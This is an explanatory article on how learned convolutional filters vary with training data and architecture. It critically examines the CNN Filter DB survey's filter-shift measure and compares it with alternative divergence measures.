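# How learned convolutional filters vary with training data, task and objective

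## What is a learned filter, and how could it show what a network was trained on?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from example images to sort, outline or generate pictures. It does most of its work with filters, which are small grids of numbers, called weights, often three by three. Each filter slides across an image and gives a large output wherever the image matches a particular pattern, such as an edge. Training starts the weights at random and adjusts them until the network performs its task well. Because every adjustment depends on the training images, the finished filters might carry some trace of those images, and of the training method too. If so, a network trained on chest X-rays would have measurably different filters from one trained on holiday photographs, and someone might be able to tell the two apart from their weights alone. Researchers have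 compared more than a billion filters to find out, partly because engineers often reuse trained networks and would like to know in advance which one suits a new task.

### One filter at work

Here is a filter that picks out vertical edges, next to an image patch three pixels high and five wide. Larger numbers mean brighter pixels, so the patch is dark on the left and bright on the right.

```
  filter              patch
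 -1   0   1           10  10  10  90  90
 -2   0   2           10  10  10  90  90
 -1   0   1           10  10  10  90  90
```

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the operation as laying the filter over the image, multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it, adding up the products, and moving the filter along. Over the three leftmost columns, the top row gives −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, the middle row −20 + 0 + 20 = 0, and the bottom row 0, so the output is 0. One pixel further right, the filter's right-hand column covers bright pixels, so the top row gives −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, the middle row −20 + 0 + 180 = 160, and the bottom row 80, for a total of 320. The last position also gives 320, because dark pixels still lie under the left column and bright ones under the right.

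The output is therefore 0, 320, 320: nothing where the patch is uniform, a large number where dark meets bright. Give the filter a quarter turn and it outputs zero everywhere, since brightness in this patch never changes from top to bottom. (An input of width i and a filter of width k leave i − k + 1 positions, here three. Networks often add a border of zeros to keep the image from shrinking. Mathematicians also flip the filter before sliding it, but for learned filters this makes no difference, because training would simply arrive at the flipped version.)

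### From one filter to a layer

A colour image consists of three grids, or channels: red, green and blue. Inside a network the number of channels grows to dozens or hundreds, each one the output of earlier filters. An ordinary convolutional layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels has a separate filter for every pairing of the two. To produce output channel i, the layer convolves each input channel j with its own filter W_ij and adds the results:

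Y_i = W_i1 ∗ X_1 + W_i2 ∗ X_2 + … (one term for each of the c_in input channels)

A convolutional layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels has c_in × c_out filters. A layer with two input channels and three output channels has six filters. With 64 input channels and 128 output channels, it has 8,192 filters, or 73,728 weights at nine per filter. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) collected the 3×3 filters of 647 publicly available networks, 1,464,797,156 in total.

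Many newer networks split convolution into two layers. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) built such a network for mobile phones. A depthwise layer first applies one filter to each input channel, without mixing channels. A pointwise layer, or 1×1 convolution, then takes weighted sums across the channels at each pixel, so its filters have no spatial pattern. With k×k filters, c_in input channels and c_out output channels, the two layers need k² × c_in + c_in × c_out weights, while an ordinary layer needs k² × c_in × c_out. For 3×3 filters and 512 channels in and out, that is about 0.27 million weights instead of 2.36 million. The split lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of some 1.3 million labelled photographs in a thousand classes, only from 71.7% to 70.6%.

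This split matters when comparing filters. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) writes the depthwise version with the same sum as above, except that each term is a single number W_ij times a shared filter K_j. So a depthwise filter holds a spatial pattern and little else, while the pointwise layer holds the strength of each connection. An ordinary layer combines pattern and strength in the same weights, so a filter may be large or near zero just because the network relies heavily, or hardly at all, on that input channel. Depthwise filters make up only about 1% of all weights in MobileNets, against 75% for the pointwise layers. But in ConvNeXt, a more recent design with 7×7 depthwise filters, they do all the spatial filtering within each block (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025, *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*).

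### What training does to the weights

An untrained filter looks like television static because its weights are random. By default, PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws each weight independently and uniformly from the range between −a and a, where a = 1/√(c_in × k²) for k×k filters on c_in input channels (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023, *The Power of Linear Combinations*). For 3×3 filters on 64 input channels, that range is roughly ±0.042. Any pattern that recurs among the finished filters therefore comes from training. Training computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower a quantity called the objective, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it. Several objectives are in common use.

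In supervised training, people have labelled each image, and the objective measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Self-supervised training uses no labels and bases its task on the images themselves.

Contrastive learning is one such method. For each image, the program makes a copy that is cropped, blurred or shifted in colour. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the objective rewards it for producing similar lists for an image and its copy, and dissimilar lists for different images. Without the second requirement, the network could score perfectly by giving every image the same list. Masked autoencoding, another self-supervised method, hides part of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing part from the rest.

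Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training aims to make the network robust to these changes. For each training image, the program searches for such a change and then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly.

An engineer with only a few hundred scans may take a network already trained on a million photographs and adapt it to the scans. The first training is called pretraining, and reusing the network for a new task is called transfer learning. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual procedure, which is to copy the first several layers into a new network, start the remaining layers with random weights, and train on the new task. The copied layers can be frozen, meaning fixed, or they can keep learning, which is called fine-tuning.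 If filters reflect the images they were first trained on, frozen layers will still reflect those images in the new task.

### Why the data might leave a trace

Filters adapt to the statistics of images, and those statistics vary. This idea is older than modern networks. *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels* (Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer, 2005) starts from an established result. If a set of detectors is chosen so that their responses to natural images are as sparse or as independent of one another as possible, the detectors resemble cells in the primary visual cortex. They respond to edges because of the structure of the images, even though edges aren't specified in advance. It is therefore plausible that images with other statistics would produce different detectors.

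*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how filters learned contrastively could reflect the training data. It studies a very simple network with one layer of filters and proves that, for a range of simple alterations to the images, the best filters are sinusoids, or regular stripes. The power spectrum of the training images determines which stripe widths the network should use. This spectrum describes how much of the variation in brightness is coarse, like a sky that darkens slowly, and how much is fine, like grass. Pushing different images apart favours widths at which the images vary little, while resistance to noise favours widths at which they vary a lot. The compromise falls in the middle range, and its exact position depends on the dataset, so the filters carry a measurable trace of the data.

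But in the same paper, Torralba and Weiss trained such networks on nine datasets, three of photographs and six of synthetic images such as fractal noise, and got stripes every time. The kind of pattern alone therefore gives no sign that the data affected the filters. It did change with the training recipe, and the filters became compact local patches under the more elaborate alterations that leading systems use. The filters were also 11×11, which made stripe widths easier to tell apart. Most filters in the large surveys are 3×3, and nine weights leave far less room for such differences.

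### Why it might not

Edges turn up in X-rays, street scenes and cartoons alike. Yosinski and colleagues observed that networks trained on natural images nearly always end up with edge detectors and blobs of colour in their first layer, whatever the dataset and whatever the objective. The pattern is so regular that its absence makes practitioners suspect a bug. (The same paper is a main source for the belief that only early layers are general in this way and that late ones specialise.)

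The same may be true of deeper layers. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, computed the main patterns of variation among the filters of each layer and found nearly the same set for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs. The patterns changed only slightly when they assigned the ImageNet labels at random, which left nothing meaningful to learn about the classes. This is good evidence that labels have little effect on filter shapes. The evidence that images have little effect is weaker, because all three datasets consist of ordinary photographs and the random-label network was still trained on real ones.

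Guth and Ménard also looked at how the channels mix and found that the labels made a large difference. The mixing weights learned from true labels and from random labels had a similarity of only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means as alike as sampling noise allows. A network may well carry a record of its training in its mixing weights, which a survey of filter shapes would miss.

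There is also a reason to doubt that a network needs its filters to fit the data at all. Suppose a pointwise layer directly follows a spatial one. Taking weighted sums of the outputs of several filters gives the same result as applying one filter that is the weighted sum of them. A 3×3 filter is a list of nine numbers, so nine random filters on one input channel are, almost without exception, enough to build any 3×3 filter whatsoever. (With many input channels the layer needs nine times as many output channels as inputs to have complete freedom, and real networks put other operations in between, which spoils the exact equivalence.)

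Gavrikov and Keuper tested this by leaving the spatial filters at their random starting values and training everything else. On CIFAR-10, networks with pointwise layers after the spatial ones, such as ResNet-50 and MobileNet v2, lost between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while networks without that arrangement lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with the pointwise layers lost 3 to 8 points, and ResNet-18, which lacks them, lost 35. So a network can do well with spatial filters that contain no information about its training images. Filters trained in the ordinary way may still contain such information, because ordinary training updates them even when the network could do well without those updates.

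### Three claims behind the word "fingerprint"

The claim that filters carry a "fingerprint" of their training data can mean three different things.

Groups of networks may differ on average. For example, the pooled filters of all the X-ray networks may have a different distribution from those of all the photograph networks. Showing this requires many networks in each group and the same architecture in both, because otherwise the difference may come from the architecture rather than the training data. On current evidence, such differences are small. *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* (2022), a follow-up to the CNN Filter DB survey, reports that filters grouped by task, image domain or dataset do not differ significantly on average.

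Another claim is that one can identify a single network's training set from its weights. Testing this requires measuring how often a program identifies the training set correctly for networks it was not trained on. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained about 16,000 small networks, each on one of five datasets, and then trained other programs to identify each network's dataset from its weights. These programs were correct fairly often, and the first-layer filters were the most useful for identifying the dataset.

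Both findings can be true, because many differences that are each too slight to notice can together identify what a network was trained on. Suppose a measurement averages 0.52 in X-ray networks and 0.50 in photograph networks, with a typical spread of 0.10 within each group. With a thousand networks of each kind, the difference in averages would be beyond reasonable doubt. With only one network, the best guess from that measurement would be right 54% of the time. Eilertsen and colleagues' simpler programs took 480 summary statistics from each network. If 480 measurements each differed this slightly and were all independent, the best guess would be right almost 99% of the time. Real measurements share a good deal of information, so the true gain is smaller.

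The remaining claim is that filter differences predict transfer, so that a network will do better on a new task the closer its filters are to those suited to that task. Testing this requires moving layers to the new task, training the rest and recording the accuracy, for enough pairs of networks to see whether accuracy tracks filter distance. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper instead argue from their finding that filters hardly vary with the kind of image. They conclude that pretraining can succeed on almost any dataset that is large and varied enough. They may be right, but they are inferring how a particular network will perform on a new task from averages across groups.

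An inference based only on the distribution of a network's filters ignores which channels each filter connects. If we shuffled the filters within each layer of a well-trained network, so that every filter connected the wrong pair of channels, the network would almost certainly be useless. But the distribution of filters would be unchanged, so comparing distributions would show no difference between the two networks.

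## How is the difference between two sets of filters measured?

Much of the evidence on filters and training data consists of values of the filter shift D, a number Gavrikov and Keuper used for their survey in *CNN Filter DB*. D is zero when the method finds no difference between two sets of filters, and it has no upper limit. Computing D requires some linear algebra and a number of choices, several of which affect the result.

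### From filters to coefficients

The method starts by removing differences in strength. It divides each 3×3 filter by its largest absolute weight, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. (A filter of nine zeros stays as it is.) The vertical-edge filter from the earlier example has a largest weight of 2. After division, and written out row by row, it becomes a list of nine numbers:

(−0.5, 0, 0.5, −1, 0, 1, −0.5, 0, 0.5)

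Stacking n such lists gives a table X with n rows and nine columns. The table is then centred by subtracting each column's average, X̄. In the full database, all nine averages are close to −0.04, so centring changes the filters very little.

Principal component analysis then describes each filter as a mixture of nine basis patterns. The first pattern is the direction in which the filters vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Singular-value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a table of numbers, finds all nine at once:

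X − X̄ = U Σ Vᵀ

The rows of Vᵀ are the patterns, or principal components, v₁ to v₉. Σ holds nine singular values, σ₁ to σ₉, in decreasing order. The share of the total variance that component i explains is

âᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₉²)

A filter's coefficient cᵢ tells how much of pattern vᵢ it contains. To find it, multiply the nine numbers of the centred filter by the nine numbers of the pattern and add up the products. Adding the patterns back together in those amounts rebuilds the filter:

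filter = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c₉v₉ + X̄

(The paper describes the rows of U as the coefficients, but this formula only works with the rows of UΣ.)

Suppose, for illustration, that one component is a plain contrast between left and right, (−1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1)/√6, and another is (1, 0, −1, −2, 0, 2, 1, 0, −1)/√12, in which the signs in the middle row are opposite to those in the outer two. If we ignore the small averages, the edge filter has a coefficient of 1.63 on the plain contrast, 0.58 on the other pattern, and zero on the remaining seven components, so two numbers describe it completely.

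All the filters in a comparison have to share one set of components. If each network had its own set, the first coefficient might measure a left-right contrast in one network and a blur in another, because components are sorted by variance and their order can differ between networks. Their signs are also arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both a component and its coefficient leaves the filter unchanged. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore pool the filters, compute one set of components from them, and express every filter in those components.

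### From coefficients to D

For each component, the method sorts the coefficients of each filter set into a histogram with 70 bins of equal width. The bins run from the smallest to the largest value across all the distributions being compared, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), an earlier version of the survey.

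Call the share of one set's filters in bin x P(x), and the other set's share Q(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P is the average, over filters drawn from P, of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x):

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

Swapping P and Q generally gives a different value, so the method adds the two directions together. The sum simplifies to

KL_sym(P, Q) = Σₓ [P(x) − Q(x)] log [P(x)/Q(x)]

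That leaves nine divergences, one for each component. D is their sum, with each weighted by the share of variance that its component explains:

D = Σᵢ âᵢ KL_sym(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

For example, suppose one component has three bins instead of 70, and its first histogram is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and its second is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Using natural logarithms (the paper doesn't state a base), each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069, and the middle bin contributes −0.2 × ln 0.75 ≈ 0.058. The total is about 0.196.

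If the second histogram is instead a spike at zero, (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), each outer bin contributes 0.19 × ln 20 ≈ 0.569, the middle bin contributes 0.186, and the total rises to about 1.32. The same histogram would result if 95% of the first set of filters, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), became zeros and the 5% that still work kept their original distribution. D would then be large even though the working filters in the two networks have identical distributions.

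If the first component explained 60% of the variance and diverged by 0.196, and the second explained the other 40% and diverged by 1.32, then D would be 0.6 × 0.196 + 0.4 × 1.32 ≈ 0.65. Weighting by variance is reasonable because it stops trivial patterns from dominating, but it also plays down components that explain less variance, even when networks differ a lot along them. Over all pairs of networks in the survey, the average shift was largest along the first component, at 0.90, and next largest along the sixth, at 0.78.

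Filters that are nearly zero complicate the comparison further. The scaling step leaves a filter at zero only if all nine weights are exactly zero. If the weights are around a millionth, it enlarges them until the largest is 1, and any noise in the filter then counts as much as a strong edge detector. It seems better to remove near-zero filters before scaling, as Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) did in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, a follow-up on adversarially trained networks, because of these filters' "hefty impact" on the earlier comparisons.

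### Degenerate layers

The survey also grades each layer separately, treating it as degenerate if its filters are mostly near zero, mostly copies of one another, or indistinguishable from random starting values. Near-zero filters pass almost nothing on to the next layer. Copies produce the same output at different strengths, so the network could use fewer of them. Random filters suggest that the layer was not properly trained.

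Sparsity, S, is the share of a layer's filters that are near zero, meaning that none of a filter's weights exceeds a hundredth of the largest weight in the layer. If the largest weight is 0.5, all nine weights of a near-zero filter lie within ±0.005. The average sparsity of layers in the database is 0.12, but more than half of the layers are below 0.01 and about a tenth are above 0.5.

Layer entropy, H, measures how evenly the filters of a layer spread over the principal components. It uses the variance shares from a decomposition of that layer alone:

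H = −Σᵢ âᵢ log₁₀ âᵢ

If one component explains 90% of the variance and another the remaining 10%, H is about 0.14. If all nine explain equal shares, H reaches its maximum of log₁₀ 9, about 0.954. Ten to the power of H can be read as an effective number of patterns, which is about 1.4 in the first case and 9 in the second. The average layer in the database has an H of 0.69, equivalent to about five patterns. The average falls from 0.75 in early layers (between five and six patterns) to 0.5 in late ones (about three).

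Random weights have no preferred direction, so a large random layer has an H near the maximum. A small random layer has a lower H, because a handful of filters will vary more in some directions than in others by luck. The cut-off for randomness therefore has to depend on the number of filters, n. To find it, Gavrikov and Keuper drew sets of between 2 and about two million random filters, a thousand times for each size, recorded the lowest entropy for each size, and fitted a curve through those values:

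T(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

A layer counts as random if its H exceeds the threshold T(n), which is 0.72 for 16 filters and 0.95 for 4,096. A layer of 16 filters with an H of 0.80 would therefore count as random, but a layer of 4,096 filters with the same H would not.

A high H doesn't prove that a layer is untrained, however. A layer containing nine quite different, clearly structured patterns in equal amounts would also have an H near 0.954, because the formula uses only the variance along each component. In practice the threshold works as a warning. Low diversity and sparsity have no natural threshold, and the authors suggest choosing one case by case.

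To test how much degenerate layers contributed to the shifts measured by D, the authors recomputed the shifts after excluding layers whose H was within 0.02 of the randomness threshold and layers that had both an H below 0.5 and a sparsity of at least 0.14. They found no clear relation between a group's share of degenerate layers and its average shift, which they attribute to the lack of well-founded thresholds. They also report that moving the sparsity cut-off changed D significantly. It is therefore hard to tell from this test how much of a given D reflects different patterns and how much reflects unused filters.

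### Shapes, and how training produces them

D compresses each comparison into one number, so it helps to look at the distributions too. Gavrikov and Keuper plotted pairs of coefficients against each other, with one dot for each filter, and named four shapes:

- *Sun*: a round cloud, densest in the middle, with both coefficients following something like a bell curve. The authors expect this of layers without much sparsity or repetition, though filters that haven't finished training can look the same.
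- *Spikes*: dots bunched at a few separate spots, because many filters are near copies of one another.
- *Symbols*: a cloud with several clumps, an off-centre peak or some other irregular form, so that the plot resembles a written character.
- *Point*: nearly all the dots at the centre, because most of the filters are near zero.

*Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* reports an extreme case of spikes, in which some layers of a brain-scan network had learned filters with only two weight values. Two values in nine positions allow just 512 different filters, so the coefficients inevitably cluster. The shapes describe how the plots look, without numerical cut-offs, and they don't rank networks by quality. One example of symbols is a large EfficientNet pretrained on a huge photo collection, which almost certainly had enough data.

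Every network also starts with the sun shape. The researchers saved a ResNet-9, a small nine-layer network, every ten passes through CIFAR-10, starting from the random weights. At first the coefficients on all nine components followed roughly Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curves. This is expected even when the software draws the weights uniformly, because each coefficient is a weighted sum of nine independent numbers, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. During training the curves became less Gaussian, keeping their width on the major components but narrowing on the minor ones.

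So at least in this network, training mostly removed variation. Random filters vary equally in every direction, but the trained filters kept that variation in a few directions and lost much of it in the others. The authors used this to find and discard networks whose trained weights had failed to load, since their coefficients still looked random.

### How large does D have to be?

Training a network twice on the same images gives different filters because the starting weights differ. A shift between two networks is interesting only if it exceeds the shift between two trainings of one network. Gavrikov and Keuper retrained several networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. For ResNet-9, D stayed below 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. For MobileNetV2, it reached 2.6 × 10⁻², about fifty times as high.

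They suspect that the difference comes from how training proceeds. The shortcut connections in ResNets may make a good solution easier to reach, while other designs may have many separate solutions that training could reach. A simpler explanation is that MobileNetV2 has far fewer 3×3 filters, which makes its histogram noisier. It has only 7,232, nearly all of them depthwise, against 729,280 in ResNet-9.

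Statisticians have worked out how much noise to expect, because banks use the same symmetric divergence, under the name population stability index, to check whether new borrowers resemble earlier ones. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the distribution of the index for two samples of sizes n and m drawn from the same source and sorted into B bins. It is approximately a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), so its average is

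(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With 70 bins and two ResNet-9s, this comes to 69 × 2/729,280 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. For two MobileNetV2s it is 69 × 2/7,232 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻². Since the weights in D add up to 1, the same averages apply to D. Sampling noise alone would make the typical shift a hundred times larger for MobileNetV2 than for ResNet-9, and would account for most of MobileNetV2's reported upper limit. The calculation is rough because it treats filters as independent draws, which they aren't, and because the approximation requires at least five expected filters in every bin, which the outermost bins may well not have. Even so, the number of filters seems to explain much of the difference between the two networks, and the retraining results give little reason to think that MobileNetV2 learns less reproducible patterns than ResNet-9.

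A D of 0.02 would therefore be far above the noise for two ResNet-9s but indistinguishable from it for two MobileNetV2s. Fixed cut-offs have misled people in banking for the same reason. One common rule, which *Metric Hub* (2026) repeats for medical data, treats an index below 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites research showing that the correct cut-off falls as samples grow and rises with the number of bins.

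With very large pools, almost any real difference is statistically significant, because sampling noise alone would make two groups of ten million filters each differ by only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. But the filters in a group come from a limited number of networks. A million filters from a single network may provide very little evidence about other networks trained on the same kind of image. A sounder test is to randomly reassign whole networks to groups many times, recompute D each time, and count how often the shift is as large as the one observed.

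Retraining a network with a new seed gives a good baseline for comparisons between individual networks. Researchers used this baseline to check whether training with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changes the filters. MobileNetV2's filters shifted somewhat more than those of most networks, but no more than when it was retrained with a new seed, so there was no sign that precision mattered.

### What D leaves out

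Because the method rescales every filter, D does not reflect filter strength, so a filter that dominates its layer counts the same as one the network hardly uses. Like any comparison of distributions, D also does not account for which channels the filters connect. Finally, D is symmetric, although transfer between two networks may work better in one direction than in the other.

Pooling the filters from all of a network's layers gives little weight to the first layer, which has only three input channels and therefore far fewer filters than layers with many channels. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-9, the first layer has 192 of the 729,280 filters, or less than 0.03%, so replacing all of them would not noticeably change a pooled D. Yet Eilertsen and colleagues found first-layer filters the most useful for identifying a network's dataset. Gavrikov and Keuper partly deal with this by also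 computing D separately for each tenth of a network's depth.

D also doesn't measure how coefficients combine, because it compares the histograms one component at a time. Suppose that half the filters in set A have coefficients (1, 1) on two components and the other half have (−1, −1), while set B is split between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). On each component, both sets have half their coefficients at 1 and half at −1, so the histograms match and D is zero, even though the sets have no filters in common. Principal component analysis doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that coefficients are uncorrelated across the pooled filters. In this example they are, but within each set they are perfectly correlated, positively in A and negatively in B.

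If a bin is empty in one histogram, the formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. To prevent this, the method raises every bin to at least some small value ε, which the paper does not specify. The choice of ε can change the result a great deal. For the histograms (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0, 1, 0), the divergence is about 5.1 when ε is one millionth and about 10.6 when it is one trillionth. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) notes that, with this kind of fix, it is difficult to choose ε and to make everyone use the same one.

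The range of the histogram also matters because it determines the width of the bins. If we merge the first two bins in the original example, the histograms become (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1), and the divergence drops from 0.196 to 0.081. Adding one network with unusual filters to a comparison can likewise widen the bins for all the other networks. The widening is limited because a vector of nine numbers between −1 and 1 has a length of at most 3, so no coefficient can lie outside ±3 before centring. But on a minor component, where most coefficients are close to zero, a few extreme filters could still leave nearly all the others in a handful of bins.

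The components and their weights also come from the pooled filters, so they change with the collection. Values of D can fairly be ranked against each other within one table, where they are computed with the same basis, bins and ε, but not across studies, even when the formula is the same.

### Other measures

Some of these problems come from the divergence itself, and other measures avoid them. The table compares the histogram (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) with three others that are increasingly concentrated at zero.

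| Measure | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Kullback–Leibler | 0.196 | 1.32 | 5.1 or 10.6, depending on ε |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.024 | 0.128 | 0.164 |
| Wasserstein, in bin widths | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The last two histograms differ only in where 2% of the filters fall, but symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence gives them very different distances from the first. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) proves that this divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the total difference between the bin shares is fixed.

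Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each histogram with the average of the two, and then averages the results. The average histogram is zero only where both histograms are, so no ε is needed, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Karasan and Hekimoğlu show that when the histograms are close, it is roughly an eighth of the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, so small shifts would look much the same with either. In their simulations with 200 observations per sample, the false alarm rate was about 4.3% for tests based on Jensen–Shannon and up to 6.1% for tests based on the symmetric divergence, against a target of 5%. The Jensen–Shannon tests were slightly less likely to detect a real change (27% instead of 32%), but that difference hardly matters with hundreds of thousands of filters.

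Neither divergence accounts for the distance between bins, so if two networks have spikes in neighbouring bins, both measures treat them as they would spikes at opposite ends of the range. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the example of one distribution entirely at 0 and another entirely at 10. The Wasserstein distance between them is 10, whereas a measure based on overlap might give the same value if they were only 1 apart. For a single coefficient, the Wasserstein distance doesn't need bins. If the two sets are the same size, one can sort the coefficients in each, pair them in order and average the gaps. This would suit filters with spikes, whose exact positions may matter little. But computed one component at a time, the distance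 would still not capture how coefficients combine.

Maximum mean discrepancy can compare all nine coefficients at once. It starts from a kernel, here meaning a function k that scores the similarity of two filters, such as a bell curve of the distance between them. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the definition

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

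where E stands for an average, X and X′ are filters drawn from one set, and Y and Y′ are filters drawn from the other. If filters resemble members of their own set more than members of the other, the result is positive. With a bell curve of width 1, the sets A and B above, for which D is zero, have a discrepancy of 0.86.

The drawback is that comparing every filter in one ResNet-9 with every filter in another would take more than 500 billion evaluations of k, so in practice one would have to work with random samples. One also has to choose the width of the bell curve. A common rule sets it to the median distance between all the observations, which again makes the result depend on what is in the comparison. Researchers who wanted their values to be comparable with later ones would have to fix the width in advance and publish it, along with the basis.

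## Do filters differ between kinds of images?

Gavrikov and Keuper, whose survey is the broadest evidence on this question, concluded that filters hardly differ between kinds of images. Filters from networks trained on faces, maps or seismic scans had much the same distribution as those from networks trained on ordinary photographs. Filters differed considerably more between network designs. But the survey includes very few networks for most kinds of images, and these often differ from the networks trained on photographs in design or task as well as in training images.

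### What the survey collected

Gavrikov and Keuper's first version of the collection, published in 2021, covered 391 publicly available networks, with 524,563,289 filters in 13,015 layers. For the 2022 version, they expanded it to 647 networks, with 1,464,797,156 filters in 21,436 layers. These networks were trained on 71 datasets, which they sorted by hand into 16 visual categories. The full list of networks in the paper's supplement shows what each category contains.

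| Visual category | Networks | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 557 | Mostly classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR |
| Handwriting | 36 | Oversized classifiers that the researchers trained themselves |
| Faces | 16 | Classifiers, detectors, generators and discriminators |
| Medical X-ray, CT and MRI | 9, 4 and 3 | Mostly classifiers and segmentation networks |
| Art | 5 | Generators that translate between photographs and paintings |
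| Seismic | 4 | Segmentation networks, three of them pretrained on ImageNet |
| Fractals | 2 | ResNet-50 classifiers |
| Textures | 2 | One generator and one discriminator |
| Astronomy | 2 | Discriminators |
| Maps | 2 | Generators that translate between maps and satellite images |
| Depth | 2 | Networks that estimate distances in photographs |
| Cars | 1 | Segmentation network |
| Plants | 1 | Disease classifier |
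| Thermal | 1 | Object detector |

(Segmentation networks outline regions of an image. Generators and discriminators come in pairs, called generative adversarial networks or GANs, in which the generator produces images and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones.)

The natural category makes up 86% of the collection, and 355 networks, more than half of the total, were trained on the thousand-class version of ImageNet. The category labels are also imprecise. "Natural" includes Fashion-MNIST, which contains tiny greyscale pictures of clothes. The depth networks take ordinary photographs as input, so "depth" describes their task rather than their images. The art networks were trained on photographs as well as paintings. The survey has no category for sketches, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

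### Categories compared with architectures

Gavrikov and Keuper found small shifts between image categories, apart from a few outliers, and concluded that filters depend little on the kind of image. They published the shifts as a heatmap with a scale from 0 to 1.2, without the exact values.

In the 2021 version, filters shifted more between individual architectures than between tasks, kinds of images or any other grouping. The 2022 paper allows a rough estimate of how far apart two networks typically are. Over all pairs, the average shift was 0.90 along the first component, 0.58 along the second, 0.69 along the third and 0.78 along the sixth, and it was lower along the other five. In the full database, these four components explain 40%, 18%, 12% and 6% of the variance. Weighting the shifts by the variance explained gives an average D between 0.6 and 0.74, which is more than a thousand times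 the shift from retraining a ResNet-9 with a new seed.

The shifts were negligible within one architecture family. Gavrikov and Keuper compared ResNet classifiers with each other and found only a few outliers, all with many near-zero filters. They took this as support for the common practice of pretraining on ImageNet even when the new task involves very different images.

The ResNets are a weak test of that idea, however, because almost all of them were trained on photographs. The comparison excludes the researchers' own oversized networks. Only three of the remaining ResNet classifiers were trained on other images, two on fractals and one on X-rays, and about 99% of the X-ray network's filters are near zero. The comparison therefore mostly shows that ResNets trained on photographs have similar filters.

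Shifts between categories can also be expected to be smaller than shifts between architectures for a mathematical reason. The architecture comparison is between individual networks, while the category comparison is between pools of networks, and pooling averages out differences. Suppose two categories each contain one network with the histogram (0.8, 0.2) and one with (0.2, 0.8). Both pools have the histogram (0.5, 0.5), so the shift between the categories is zero, but the average divergence between a network in one category and a network in the other is 0.83. In general, with the same components and bins, the divergence between two pools can't exceed the average divergence between their members, if that average weights each member by its share of its pool.

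Individual networks differ greatly, and a category with only one network doesn't average out those differences. It would probably stand out from a large pool even if images had no effect on filters.

### The outliers

The medical categories stood out most because their coefficient distributions had sharp spikes. Gavrikov and Keuper later traced the spikes mainly to one unusual architecture. They also discuss plants, textures, handwriting and fractals.

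Gavrikov and Keuper point out that the plants category has only one network. Its architecture may matter too. In their list, it has exactly as many 3×3 filters as MobileNetV2, so it is probably a MobileNetV2 or a close relative. Its filters would then be mostly depthwise, unlike those of the large ResNets that contribute so much to the natural category.

According to the paper, the texture filters are shifted because they all come from a single GAN discriminator, and discriminators have nearly random filters. But the list of models also includes a texture generator with almost as many filters, so the discriminator accounts for only about half of them. That may still be enough to explain the shift. However, the astronomy filters come entirely from discriminators, so they should stand out at least as much, and the paper doesn't mention astronomy as an outlier.

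All 36 handwriting networks learned from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or Kuzushiji-MNIST, a similar set of Japanese characters. These tasks are easy for large networks, and many of the networks' layers are degenerate. The coefficients of the MNIST networks form tall spikes, especially around zero. The main chart of visual categories leaves out handwriting and compares the other 15.

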